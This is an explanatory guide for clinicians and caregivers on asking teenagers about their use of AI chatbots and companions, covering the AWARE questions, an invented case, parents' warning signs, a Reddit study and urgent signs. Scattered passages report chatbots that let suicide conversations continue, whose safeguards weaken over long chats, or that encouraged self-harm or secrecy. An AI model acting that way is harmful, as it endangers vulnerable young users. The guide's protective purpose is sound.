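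In an article for parents published by UMass Chan Medical School, three of the four recommend assuming that a teenager uses chatbots, because most do, and asking, "When you use chatbots like ChatGPT, what do you talk about?" They think some teenagers would hear "Do you talk to chatbots?" as an accusation.

Saba's opening question is easier to answer with a no, which ends the subject. The UMass wording avoids that, and its assumption is right for most teenagers. But only a minority confide in chatbots, and a 13-year-old who uses one for French homework may be puzzled at being asked what they "talk about" with it. A clinician can assume a little less by asking which chatbots the patient uses, if any, and then what for.

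A friendly opening needs to be followed by specific questions. *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, a blog post by the psychiatrist John Torous, describes a short case that he and his team sent to more than 100 clinicians. The case was about a man with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder who had stopped going to a helpful support group and was spending several hours a night with a chatbot that, he said, "understands me better than anyone". Most of the clinicians responded with curiosity, but many (the post does not give a number) failed to explore how much he used it and in what pattern. What clinicians write about a case may differ from what they would ask in a consulting room. Torous recommends asking about the amount and timing of use, the topics, what the patient gets from it, what it has replaced, and which chatbot it is.

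Nagata and colleagues sensibly advise paediatricians to ask about motives and emotional reliance as well as time. They also suggest considering a brief scale, and they reproduce one with 11 items, including "I feel less confident in my abilities without generative AI." They give no cut-off, and a teenager could agree with that item just because they use AI for homework. A clinician who likes the items can use them to start a conversation without adding up a score.

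### The AWARE questions

The AWARE framework by Hudon and colleagues is the most detailed published guide. Its letters stand for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning.

The questions about AI use cover which systems the patient uses, how often and in what circumstances. One question is "What types of personal or health information do you share with AI?" Patients may have typed in a history of abuse, the names of their medicines or a relative's secrets without knowing how the company stores this information. Sharing it does not mean that the patient has a problem with AI, but the patient may want to know where it goes.

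The next question is why the young person uses AI, because the reason is often more informative than the number of hours. Hudon and colleagues suggest asking "What needs does AI meet that other resources do not?" Someone who uses it to organise essays needs few further questions. Someone who uses it for comfort may need more, depending partly on the diagnosis. Torous explains that a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel better each time a chatbot offers reassurance, yet come to need reassurance more. A depressed patient may go over the same painful thoughts with a chatbot that keeps responding.

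The attachment questions include "How would you describe your relationship with AI?" and "What is it like when you are unable to use AI?" Unlike the withdrawal items on addiction scales, the second question lets patients explain whether they miss a homework tool or a character. Hudon and colleagues treat attachment separately from harm because the bond may matter clinically even when the patient is doing well. They warn against assuming that someone who prefers AI to people is ill or will become more dependent.

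The questions on reality and risk cover whether AI has affected the patient's beliefs or judgement (for example, "Have you ever used AI to understand what is real and what is not?") and the patient's safety ("Have you discussed suicide or self-harm with AI?"). The answers can show that a chatbot has become involved in a crisis, but they do not measure how much danger the patient is in.

The last group of questions is about daily life. One is "How, if at all, has using AI changed your sleep?", and Hudon and colleagues use the same form for school or work, relationships and treatment. The words "if at all" make it easy to report no change. The clinician also listens for improvements, since a patient may be coping better with anxiety while going to bed later. These questions come closest to assessing functional impairment, the requirement that both sides of the gaming dispute took seriously.

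AWARE is not a screening tool, nobody has validated it, and Hudon and colleagues call its five domains provisional. They want researchers to check first whether the questions cover the right topics, and then whether clinicians who use them take better histories. They also advise against using it the same way with every patient. The guide lists 28 questions, not counting a shorter set in a summary table, and asking them all would leave little time for anything else. How much to ask depends on why the patient has come, how they answer the first questions and how much time remains.

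### Adapting the questions for teenagers

AWARE was written for psychiatry in general, so clinicians have to adapt it for teenagers. The first change is to see the patient alone for part of the visit, as recommended for the HEADSS interview, because a teenager may have been complaining to a chatbot about the parent who came with them. It helps to tell the family at the start that every patient of this age gets some private time, so that nobody takes it as a sign of suspicion. Before the private time, the parent can describe what they have noticed about sleep, school or friends.

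The clinician then explains the limits of confidentiality before asking anything sensitive. The rules depend on local law, but the usual exceptions are abuse and a serious risk to the patient or someone else. The clinician might say, "What you tell me stays private unless I'm worried that you or somebody else could get badly hurt. If that happens, I'll try to talk with you first about who needs to know." A patient who learns of the exceptions only after describing a suicide plan may feel tricked.

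Some teenagers think a chatbot is more confidential than a doctor. The UMass clinicians want them to know that companies may store their conversations, use them to train new models or let staff review them, and that a data breach could expose what they wrote. This advice is useful but best saved for the end, because Kahlon and colleagues recommend exploring the benefits before the concerns, and a privacy warning halfway through an answer could sound like a telling-off.

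Torous suggests asking whether the patient would share a transcript. Kahlon and colleagues would invite patients to bring both their own messages and the chatbot's replies. They want to see the patient's messages because "the prompt frequently contains the diagnosis". It is better to ask a teenager for one exchange of their choice than for the whole phone. A long transcript may contain friends' secrets or sexual roleplay, and a clinician who takes it away has to read it in time to act on anything dangerous.

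"AI companion" is a researcher's term, so a teenager who confides in ChatGPT may truthfully say she has never used one. Snapchat's My AI is part of an app for messaging friends, and 26% of the Belgian students had used it for mental health support. Clinicians can follow the example of McBain and colleagues, who named five chatbots, including My AI and Character.AI, before asking their questions. They also asked about feeling "sad, angry, nervous, or stressed" instead of relying on the term "mental health" alone.

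The table gives simpler versions of the AWARE questions for a patient of about 13 to 15. Nobody has tested this wording either.

| AWARE domain | A plainer question | What to listen for |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | "Which ones do you use, if any? ChatGPT, Snapchat's AI, apps with characters?" | Several systems used for different purposes |
| Why | "What do you use it for when it isn't schoolwork?" | Fun, advice, company, or calming down |
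| Attachment | "What was it like the last time you couldn't use it?" | Boredom, inconvenience or real distress |
| Reality and risk | "Has it ever told you something that other people said was wrong?" | Whether the patient can doubt the chatbot |
| Reality and risk | "Have you ever told it that you wanted to hurt yourself or die?" | Any yes, or a long hesitation |
| Effect on functioning | "Has it changed how you sleep, or how much you see your friends?" | Changes for better or worse, and when they began |

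It is also worth asking, "Who else knows about this?" *Digital Media Use and Psychosocial Health among Adolescent Boys and Young Men* includes among its signs of concern using AI as the main outlet for sensitive worries while telling friends and trusted adults little. A boy who asks ChatGPT about his body and also talks to his brother is in a safer position than one who asks only ChatGPT.

HEEADSSS has no agreed place for AI, but the opening question fits under activities, after friends, games and social media. The follow-ups can go in the sections that cover their topics: homework under education, romantic roleplay under sexuality, and personal details or photographs under safety. The question about whether a young person has told a chatbot they want to die belongs under suicide and depression, where the clinician will already be asking directly about suicidal thoughts.

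Paediatricians who use the five Cs instead can ask about AI under calm or crowding out. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots* recommends using the five Cs for this purpose and making AI a routine topic, like social media or sleep. One of the easy questions it suggests for parents, "How are your friends using it?", would also suit a clinician with a shy patient. A 14-year-old can describe what her friends do without admitting anything, and often goes on to talk about her own use.

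### A worked example

Owen is an invented 15-year-old who sees his paediatrician in November about headaches and tiredness. His mother says he is always in his room. The doctor explains to both of them the private part of the visit and the limits of confidentiality, and then his mother goes to the waiting room.

After asking about home and school, the doctor says that many people Owen's age use ChatGPT, Snapchat's AI or apps with characters, and asks which ones he uses, if any. Owen says ChatGPT, for school and "sort of for talking". The doctor asks what he talks about when it isn't school. Owen says that his friends stopped inviting him out in September, and that he goes over it with ChatGPT at night.

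The doctor asks Owen to talk her through last night, because he would probably guess if she asked how many hours he spends on ChatGPT. He says he went to bed at half past ten and was on his phone until about one. He offers to show her the phone's screen-time record, which has ChatGPT open past midnight on four of the last five school nights.

She asks what he gets from it that he doesn't get from people. He says it never gets bored of him, though he would rather have his friends back. Nobody else knows about these conversations. The last time he couldn't use it was a weekend at his grandmother's, where there was no signal. He was annoyed on the first evening and then slept well.

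The doctor asks Owen whether his AI companion has ever told him something he wasn't sure about. He says it called his friends jealous, which he doubts because it has heard only his side. He has been late for school three times this month and has dropped out of chess club. The doctor asks which came first, the late nights or leaving the club. He says he left the club in September because his old friends go there, and the late nights began about two weeks later.

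That last question takes a few seconds and helps the doctor judge whether ChatGPT caused Owen's isolation. He seems to have lost his friends first and then turned to ChatGPT for company, although the late nights may now be making things worse. If he had left the club because he was too tired after nights with ChatGPT, the chatbot would be a more likely cause. Owen may be misremembering the order, so the doctor treats his answer as a clue.

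Later, in the part of the interview about mood, she asks whether he has ever told ChatGPT that he wanted to hurt himself or die. He says no. She then asks him directly whether he has had thoughts of killing himself, because a teenager can have such thoughts without telling anyone, even a chatbot. He says no again, though he has felt low since September, and she goes on to her usual questions about depression.

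Her note on his use of AI has four sentences:

> He uses ChatGPT for schoolwork. Since losing contact with friends in September, he has also used it for company on most school nights, often until 1 a.m. (consistent with phone record). He finds it easier than talking to people but would prefer his friends. He was mildly annoyed by a weekend without it, and he questions its advice. He is tired and has been late for school three times this month. He left chess club before the late-night use began. He has told no one else about the chats. He denies discussing suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT and, when asked separately, denies suicidal thoughts. Mood assessment is recorded below.

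Hudon and colleagues point out that writing "uses ChatGPT" in a patient's notes is of little clinical use. A colleague reading Owen's note can tell what he uses ChatGPT for, how he feels about it and how his sleep has changed, and can compare this with his next visit. The note does not label him as addicted or include a score. It also records his answer about ChatGPT separately from his answer about suicide. In their sample note, Hudon and colleagues record that a patient denies using AI for support with suicidal thoughts, and they warn that this does not document the absence of suicide risk.

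Before writing the note, the doctor should check who can read it. In some clinics, parents can open a teenager's records through an online portal, and Owen's mother could learn about the conversations that way before he has decided what to tell her.

### Answers that need an immediate suicide or psychosis assessment

Some answers mean that the clinician should stop asking about AI and turn to the patient's safety. A standard suicide assessment is needed at once if a young person:

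- has told a chatbot about wanting to die, a suicide plan or self-harm;
- has asked it about ways to die, or used it to write a goodbye message;
- has turned to it during a suicidal crisis;
- says that it encouraged suicide or self-harm, or advised against telling anyone.

As with any patient at risk, the clinician then asks whether the thoughts are present now, whether the patient has a plan or intends to act, what means are within reach and whether there have been earlier attempts. Many clinicians use a structured interview such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Someone should stay with the patient during these questions. A serious risk is one of the exceptions to confidentiality that the clinician explained at the start.

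Clinicians can also usefully ask what the chatbot replied. The UMass clinicians note that chatbots often let a conversation about suicide continue even after giving a crisis line number, and that their safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations. Kahlon and colleagues describe an interview study of 19 people who used chatbots for mental health support. Some felt rejected when a safety message interrupted them, and one began to censor what they typed. A teenager who has learned to avoid safety messages may be just as guarded with a doctor, so if a patient says "it just told me to ring a number", the clinician can ask what they did next.

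The signs of possible psychosis are harder to recognise, because many healthy teenagers talk about chatbots as if they were people. Saying "He really gets me" about a Character.AI character is not a delusion. The clinician can ask what the patient thinks the character is when the app is closed. Most will say it is a program, perhaps with embarrassment. The patient needs a psychosis assessment if they are certain that a chatbot is sending them secret messages, has chosen them for a mission or is plotting against them, and cannot consider any other explanation. They also need one if they have stopped sleeping and become convinced, with a chatbot's agreement, that they have extraordinary powers.

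Kahlon and colleagues describe a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia who had been stable on medication. He asked ChatGPT for ordinary advice about home safety and came to read its standard replies as personal warnings. He stopped taking his antipsychotic, kept checking his home and relapsed. A clinician who asked only whether he used ChatGPT, and for what, might have heard "home safety tips" and moved on. The clinician would also have needed to ask what he thought the replies meant.

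These alarming cases do not show that chatbots cause psychosis. A 2026 review that Kahlon and colleagues cite collected 26 apparent cases of psychosis during heavy chatbot use, but its data cannot establish how common they are. Nagata and colleagues describe a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. As with depression, causation could run in either direction, and the clinician does not need to know which before acting. The assessment covers hallucinations, suspicious or grandiose beliefs, disordered thinking, sleep, drug use and family history, as it would if the patient had never used AI.

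Hudon and colleagues also say that violence and decisions to stop treatment need the usual clinical assessment. If a teenager has told a chatbot about plans to hurt a classmate, the clinician follows the normal procedure for a threat. If the teenager has stopped taking a prescribed medicine on a chatbot's advice, the prescriber needs to know that day, because stopping some psychiatric drugs suddenly can be dangerous.

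## Warning signs for parents and other caregivers

Parents often notice a change in a child before any clinician does, but many do not know whether the child uses a chatbot. In *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report on Pew's autumn 2025 survey of teenagers and their parents. Although 64% of the teenagers used chatbots, only 51% of the parents thought their own teenager did. Another 18% thought their teenager did not, and about three in ten were unsure. Monica Anderson, who worked on the survey, told Fortune (2026) that there is no such mismatch for social media apps like Instagram and TikTok, because parents know more about their children's use of them.

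Only 18% of parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, the kind of use that would interest a clinician most. About four in ten had never discussed chatbots with their teenager. Most of the young people in the RAND survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Some may have been hiding it from parents who would disapprove, but many parents had never asked about it.

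### The published lists

Several organisations have told caregivers what to look for. The shortest list, in the Pennsylvania Department of Health's guidance for paediatric practices, *AI Companions*, has five signs: pulling away from family and friends, giving up hobbies, mood changes, falling grades and preferring AI to people.

*Is AI Dangerous for Children?* (2025), a fact sheet from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP), lists nine warning signs, including lost sleep, lying about AI use and outbursts when parents set limits. A second AACAP fact sheet, *AI Chatbots* (July 2026), warns that some teenagers come to prefer AI to friends or family and grow isolated, and it tells parents to see a doctor about related changes in mood or behaviour.

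Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to AI Companions and Relationships* has the longest list, with nine signs of unhealthy attachment or risky use and six further reasons to take action. The American Academy of Pediatrics' June 2026 advice to clinicians and The Jed Foundation's *Why Your Teen Shouldn’t Be Using AI Companions* each give a short list. Two other guides, Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth* and Child Mind Institute's *AI Chatbots and Teens*, are mainly about how to talk to children.

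| Source | Withdrawal from people | Preferring AI to people | Dropped interests | Mood changes | Trouble at school | Lost sleep | Evidence cited for the signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Pennsylvania | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | None; cites a report on how children use AI |
| AACAP, 2025 | Yes | – | Yes | Outbursts over limits | Cheating with AI | Yes | None |
| AACAP, 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | None |
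| Common Sense Media | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A comparison with internet addiction |
| American Academy of Pediatrics | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | A long reference list, not tied to the signs |
| The Jed Foundation | Yes | – | – | Irritability | – | Yes | A general appeal to research and other bodies' guidance |
| Children and Screens | – | – | – | – | – | – | No list; relies largely on named experts |
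| Child Mind Institute | More time on devices than with people | – | – | – | – | – | No list; relies on clinicians, researchers and five references |

The lists agree most about withdrawal, but later lists may have copied earlier ones, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. According to Newport Healthcare's *The Dangers of AI Chatbots for Teen Mental Health*, the 2025 report by Robb and Mann gave parents three signs: social withdrawal, declining grades and a preference for AI companions. Pennsylvania's five signs include all three, and the Jed Foundation names Common Sense Media among the organisations whose guidance it followed.

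The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI and Digital Literacy* cites a "growing body of evidence" for the state health department's guidance but does not say what that evidence is. Common Sense Media acknowledges that there has been no formal long-term research on addiction to AI companions. It compares such addiction with internet addiction, and so draws on the addiction model behind many questionnaires. Some features of that model, such as distress without the technology, also appear on the lists of warning signs for parents.

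Nobody appears to have checked any of these lists against outcomes. Researchers could ask parents to tick the signs they had noticed, then have clinicians interview the children without seeing the answers. Without such a study, nobody knows how many children with a given sign have a problem with AI. A common sign will produce many false positives.

### What each sign can mean

Withdrawal is on every list and is one of the least specific signs. A 14-year-old who stops coming down to dinner may be depressed, bullied, using drugs or in love, or may want more privacy than he did at 12. Loss of interest in hobbies is a main symptom of depression. Falling grades, mood changes and poor sleep can accompany any of these troubles, and the Jed Foundation's list adds headaches, stomach aches and changes in appetite. The foundation accurately calls its list signs of emotional distress, since most of them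 would look the same in a child who had never used AI.

These signs are more useful when a parent compares them with how the child used to behave. In its advice on loneliness, Children and Screens quotes an expert who calls a "change from baseline" the most important sign. A girl who has always spent Saturdays drawing alone is less of a worry than one who spent them with friends until October. But the change doesn't show its cause, which could as easily be loneliness as a chatbot.

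Secrecy and anger are slightly more informative. AACAP lists lying about AI use as a warning sign, and Children's Health, a hospital system, tells parents to watch for a child who hides the device. But a boy who turns his phone over when his father walks in may be hiding a girlfriend or a gambling app. If he shouts when his father takes the phone away, he may be angry about losing his friends' messages. A parent can learn more by noticing whether he minds losing the chatbot more than losing games or group chats.

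A few signs point specifically to AI, including preferring a chatbot to people, becoming distressed when separated from an AI companion, having romantic feelings for a character, and taking every problem to the chatbot. Even these signs do not establish harm, and a parent will probably see only the general signs unless the child mentions the specific ones or the parent reads the conversations.

AACAP's list also includes using AI to cheat, bully classmates, and create sexual or violent content. These are conduct problems that may need a quick response. A boy who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate has done something serious, but he may have no attachment to any chatbot.

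A list of warning signs is little help to parents who have noticed nothing wrong. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine did not know that he was in a suicidal crisis, according to The Public's Radio. They found his long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone after his death. Megan Garcia, who like the Raines sued an AI company, described a more visible change to senators. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had withdrawn more and more from everyday life, and WFTV reports that he died as she was trying to limit his screen time.

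### What parents and teenagers write on Reddit

The most direct comparison of what parents and teenagers notice is *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 3.2 million Reddit posts, from January 2023 to mid-July 2026, from six parenting forums and two forums for teenagers. They used keyword searches and a language model to narrow these to 1,628 posts about young people and AI companions, with 1,489 from the teenagers' forums and 139 from the parenting forums.

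The researchers read some of the posts to develop 20 categories. They compared another language model's choices with those of two human coders on 100 posts, then had the model categorize every post. A post could fit several categories or none.

| What the post describes | Teenagers' forums | Parenting forums |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
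| Risk: sexual or age-inappropriate content | 6% | 47% |
| Risk: attachment or dependence | 19% | 16% |
| Risk: AI replacing contact with people | 9% | 9% |
| Benefit: emotional support | 27% | 5% |
| Benefit: entertainment or creativity | 12% | 14% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute these differences to what parents can notice. Dependence can leave signs outside the chat, such as a light under the bedroom door at two in the morning, so parents raise it nearly as often as teenagers do. Sexual messages leave fewer such signs, but they stand out as soon as a parent reads the chat. A girl can tell a chatbot about a row with her best friend without staying up late, and a parent who skims the conversation will see nothing unusual.

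The apps named in the posts fit this account. Parents mentioned general assistants such as ChatGPT about as often as teenagers did (22% of parents' posts and 20% of teenagers'), but mentioned companion apps only half as often (24% and 49%). But parents named one companion app, PolyBuzz, more often than teenagers did, typically after finding it on a child's phone. Parents may learn which companion app their child uses only when something has gone wrong.

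Parents' and teenagers' posts describe different things even where the percentages match. In posts about dependence, parents described catching a child on Character.AI after bedtime. Teenagers described how being dependent felt, and one asked during an outage how to hold back thoughts of suicide. In posts about losing contact with people, parents feared that a child would go to a chatbot instead of to them, while teenagers also described losing touch with friends and partners. Loneliness was prominent in the teenagers' posts and largely absent from the parents'.

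The account is plausible, but people's reasons for posting could produce a similar pattern. A mother who finds sexual messages has an urgent reason to ask strangers for advice, but she has little reason to post that ChatGPT calmed her son down before an exam. Parents may therefore know about more emotional support than they mention. Berkane and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to use parenting forums when there is trouble.

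With only 139 parenting posts, the small differences mean little. Dependence came up in 22 of them (16%). Even if the 139 were a random sample of parents' posts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 23%, so it is safer to say that parents and teenagers raised dependence at similar rates than that teenagers raised it more. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps on sexual content and emotional support. However, the language model was less reliable at recognising emotional support as a benefit (kappa of 0.57 against the human coders) than sexual content as a risk (0.85).

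The two groups were also not from the same families. Parents wrote about children of any age, so some of their alarm about sexual content concerned children much younger than the teenagers on the other forums. Nobody verifies ages on those forums. The researchers also kept any post that named a companion app, even if it only complained that the app was down. If teenagers wrote more of these complaints than parents did, the teenagers' percentages for both risks and benefits are too low. The real gap on emotional support would then be wider than the reported one, and the gap on sexual content would be narrower. A study that questioned parents and teenagers from the same households would avoid most of these problems.

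### What caregivers and young people can each report

Research on suicidal thoughts shows how much parents can miss. In *Depression and suicidal behavior in adolescents*, researchers used the same interview item with 34 adolescents and their parents. Twenty-three adolescents reported being suicidal, but the parents of only 13 of them reported this. Parents also reported it for two adolescents who denied it.

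*Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* found a similar pattern among American families. Caregiver and child both reported the child's thoughts of suicide in 5.0% of pairs, only the child did in 8.3%, and only the caregiver did in 2.5%. Both studies are good reasons to ask the parent and the child separately and to take a yes from either one seriously, though neither study was about chatbots.

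Parents are most useful when they describe what they have seen and when it happened. "She has been up past midnight since half-term and gave up netball in November" is more useful to a psychiatrist than "she's addicted to her phone". Parents can tell a clinician when the late nights began, which activities the child dropped and in what order, what the school has reported, what else was happening at home, and what the child was like a year ago. Bank statements may also help, since Common Sense Media notes that many companion apps sell subscriptions for about $7 to $15 a month.

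Berkane and colleagues cite research in which parents treated single events, such as flirting or a mention of suicide, as high risk, while experts looked for patterns over time. For most problems the experts' approach is better, and a parent can help by keeping brief notes on sleep and school for two weeks before the appointment. But nobody should wait for a pattern before responding to a mention of suicide.

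Only the young person can say what they use the chatbot for, whether they have tried to stop, and whether they would rather be with friends. In *Perceived need and barriers to adolescent mental health care*, 31.3% of adolescents aged 13 to 17 said their parents knew little or nothing about their feelings. Parents also can't see some effects of AI. The young adults surveyed by Milton and colleagues described feeling inadequate because they thought their own abilities were fading, and a mother who saw only good marks would have no reason to suspect this.

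Parents can more easily find out how long their child uses AI than why. Among the adults Suh and colleagues studied, the purpose of use seemed to matter more than the hours. If a father reports that his son spends three hours a night on ChatGPT, the clinician has good reason to ask the son what he uses it for.

### Conversation, monitoring and bans

The organisations disagree about whether parents should forbid AI companions. Common Sense Media and the Jed Foundation advise against them for anyone under 18. AACAP urges parents to strongly consider restricting or removing access, and Children and Screens suggests considering a ban. The American Academy of Pediatrics thinks it is unrealistic to tell families to avoid all chatbots, because companies have built them into search engines, social media and games.

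This disagreement is partly about definitions. Common Sense Media's guide distinguishes companions from "task-focused" tools such as ChatGPT, so a parent could follow both sets of advice by blocking companion apps and allowing ChatGPT. But a teenager can also confide in ChatGPT, which a ban on companion apps would not prevent.

In the Reddit study, 39% of the parenting posts described restricting access, 37% described supervision and 32% described talking to the child about rules or risks. Only 3% described using the AI together. Supervision mostly meant reading chat logs, which works well for finding sexual content but poorly for recognising reliance. One parent knew her child was deleting the chats. OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) points out that parental controls work only if children have their own accounts.

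No study appears to have compared how talking, monitoring and banning affect teenagers who use AI companions. The nearest evidence on trust comes from families under much greater strain. *Parents of Adolescents Who Experience Suicidal Phenomena*, a scoping review, found that punishing suicidal behaviour, fighting over it or avoiding the subject damaged the relationship between parent and child. Parents who talked to their children more, acknowledged their feelings and compromised grew closer to them.

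Digital Wellness Lab's *Family Digital Wellness Guide* says that adolescents are more likely to keep to limits they consider fair and helped to set. This is sensible, but the American Academy of Pediatrics' media plan, also a joint agreement, did not change how families engaged with their rules in its trial. Conversation is preferable to monitoring mainly because a parent has no other easy way to learn whether a teenager uses a chatbot for emotional support. Using the chatbot together is unlikely to reveal this, because few teenagers will confide in it while a parent watches.

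Young people who discover that their parents have been secretly reading their AI conversations may move to another app and stop confiding in their parents. Parents can reduce this risk by saying beforehand what they will look at and why. In *How AI Chatbots Affect Kids*, Parga-Belinkie suggests having children use AI in shared rooms, offering to look through the chats with them, and explaining that this isn't "spying".

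Closer supervision is easier to justify for a nine-year-old, or for a teenager who has recently self-harmed. AACAP recommends it for young people with depression or other mental health problems. One parent wrote on Reddit that they found a companion app only when they searched their child's phone after an episode of self-harm. Most people would agree that safety mattered more than privacy in that situation.

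A sudden ban can also remove a lonely teenager's main source of comfort. Common Sense Media advises parents to agree on a gradual reduction, with time limits and regular check-ins, while helping the child reconnect with friends or activities. Sewell Setzer died while his mother was trying to limit his screen time. His case cannot establish that the limits contributed to his death, but it is a reason to watch a distressed child closely while reducing use, and to involve a clinician beforehand if the child has talked about suicide.

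### Five questions a caregiver can ask

The Child Mind Institute warns that just telling teenagers "Don't do this" works badly, and recommends curiosity instead. The first three questions below adapt wording from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the Child Mind Institute and the Jed Foundation. The other two are about things only the young person knows. Nobody has tested the five questions as a set.

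1. **"How are you using AI at the moment?"** This leaves room for homework, stories and company, and does not accuse anyone of anything.
2. **"What do you find helpful about it, and what isn't?"** A teenager who can name a drawback is already thinking critically about it.
3. **"Has it ever said anything creepy or strange to you?"** This invites a child to mention sexual content or bad advice without having to explain how the conversation began.
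4. **"When you've had a bad day, who do you usually tell?"** If the answer is only a chatbot, the parent can help to find a person as well.
5. **"Have you ever wanted to use it less?"** A yes may reveal a struggle that nobody else has seen, and the parent can ask what made it hard.

One or two of these questions are enough for a car journey. If the child admits to something worrying, "I'm glad you told me" is a better first response than a new rule. If a parent confiscates the phone immediately, the child may not answer honestly again.

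### Signs that need help the same day

Common Sense Media's six reasons to take action put mentions of self-harm and hopelessness alongside secrecy and reluctance to cut down. Secrecy can wait for an ordinary appointment. A caregiver should get professional help the same day if a young person:

- talks or writes about wanting to die, or seems to be preparing for it;
- has self-harmed, or says that a chatbot encouraged it;
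- shows possible signs of psychosis, such as hearing voices, being certain that a chatbot is sending secret messages, or hardly sleeping for days while seeming confused or frightened;
- threatens to seriously hurt somebody else.

In the United States, anyone can call or text 988, the suicide and crisis line, or text HOME to 741741. If the young person has taken an overdose, is badly injured or is in immediate danger, the caregiver should call 911, or the local emergency number in another country. Someone should stay with the young person until help arrives, and put medicines and weapons out of reach.

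Caregivers should keep any worrying conversation rather than delete the app, because the clinician may need to read it. Teenagers write dark stories with AI characters, so a message about dying may be fiction. A parent who finds such a message can ask the young person directly about suicide and call a crisis line for advice, even late at night.

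## What to do with the answers, and whether to ask everyone

For many patients, a clinician needs to do very little after asking about AI companions. The table sorts patients' answers into three patterns. Nobody has tested whether sorting patients this way leads to better results.

| Pattern | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Casual use | A 13-year-old uses ChatGPT for homework and writes stories with a character at weekends | Brief advice, and the same question at the next check-up |
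| Comfort, with daily life intact | A 16-year-old talks to a chatbot after rows with her parents, sleeps well and sees her friends | A conversation about other support, and a follow-up visit |
| Harm or danger | A 15-year-old is up until one with a chatbot and keeps arriving late at school | Assessment for depression, anxiety and ADHD, and work with the family; urgent care for self-harm or fixed false beliefs |

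### Casual use and use for comfort

A minute or two of advice is enough for teenagers who use chatbots casually. The American Academy of Pediatrics suggests choosing the most protective privacy settings and reminding teenagers that they don't have to tell a chatbot everything or answer it truthfully. It also wants families to practise spotting misinformation and noticing when a chatbot affects their mood. The academy also suggests adding chatbots to the family media plan, but the plan made no measurable difference in its own trial, so a busy doctor could leave that out.

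When a patient uses a chatbot for comfort, the clinician needs to know what other support the patient has. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a guide for primary care and psychiatry, recommends finding out whether the chatbot supplements human care and company or replaces them. For example, a boy might stop seeing his counsellor because the chatbot is easier to talk to.

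The guide recommends chatbots only for low-risk tasks, such as tracking symptoms or practising skills between sessions, and never as the main help in a crisis. The evidence of benefit is modest even for those tasks. Some studies found short-term improvements in anxiety and depression, but in one meta-analysis little of the benefit remained three months later. Many trials compared the chatbot with a waiting list or information alone, so they can't show that it is as good as a therapist.

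Some of these patients want more help than they have. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24,132 students in England for *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support*. In the past year, 662 of the students (2.7%) had used general-purpose AI for mental health support. Of those 662, 92% had also used other kinds of support, yet 63% of those who answered the question wanted more. A clinician can ask, "Is that enough help, or would you like more?" A follow-up visit after a month or two would show whether the patient's sleep and friendships have got worse, though no study has tested that interval.

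### Use that does harm or signals danger

Owen, the invented 15-year-old with headaches, fits the third pattern because he is losing sleep and arriving late at school. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that the academy's 2026 policy advises checking for ADHD, anxiety or depression when a young person's media use is problematic. A depressed teenager may talk to a chatbot because she can't sleep, an anxious one may do so because classmates frighten him, and one with ADHD may find it hard to stop. Unlike problematic chatbot use, all three conditions have established treatments.

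Owen has felt low since September, so his doctor would assess him for depression first. With his agreement, she could then bring his mother back in to discuss charging his phone outside the bedroom and whether he would like to try a club his old friends don't attend. She would see him again within a few weeks. If his mood and sleep improved and he still talked to ChatGPT in the afternoons, she could leave that alone.

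Some patients need a plan that fits another diagnosis they have. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* proposes that patients who constantly seek reassurance from a chatbot should monitor their use, practise tolerating distress and cut back in steps. These ideas extend established therapy for the condition, but nobody has evaluated them for chatbots. For adolescents who injure themselves, *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* recommends harm reduction, which means adding other ways of coping while working towards the patient's own goals. If a girl talks to a chatbot when she feels like cutting herself, a therapist taking this approach would help her find alternatives before asking her to give up the chatbot.

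Suicidal thoughts, recent self-harm and possible psychosis need the usual urgent assessment. It is worth asking about chatbots again once treatment has begun. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a mission. After six weeks of antipsychotic treatment he had improved little, become more secretive and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. His doctors needed to know about his chatbot use, whether or not it had strengthened his beliefs.

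### Why sudden removal may be risky

A child may be distressed if his parents delete a chatbot as soon as they hear it is keeping him awake. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned against sudden separation when Character.AI was about to bar under-18s from its chats in November 2025. She supported the ban, but told KQED, in *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, that some children might feel "like their best friend just died". Before the ban, the company limited users' daily hours and gave them lists of mental health resources, but Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought it should have weaned them off more slowly.

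*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on such losses. The researchers collected 30 cases in which a company shut down, restricted or changed an AI companion, and had enough data to analyse 19 of them. They used software that classifies language to compare Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before each change with those from the first two weeks after it, about 7.1 million in all. They used three unrelated forums to account for other events.

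After an average change, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5%, though the plausible range ran from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The odds rose by 10% for anxiety and 6% for stress. These are relative increases, so if 20 posts in 1,000 had contained suicidal language before, about 22 would afterwards.

Changes that removed a way of relating to the companion had worse immediate effects on suicidal language and loneliness than changes that left the relationship possible. Loneliness also rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations.

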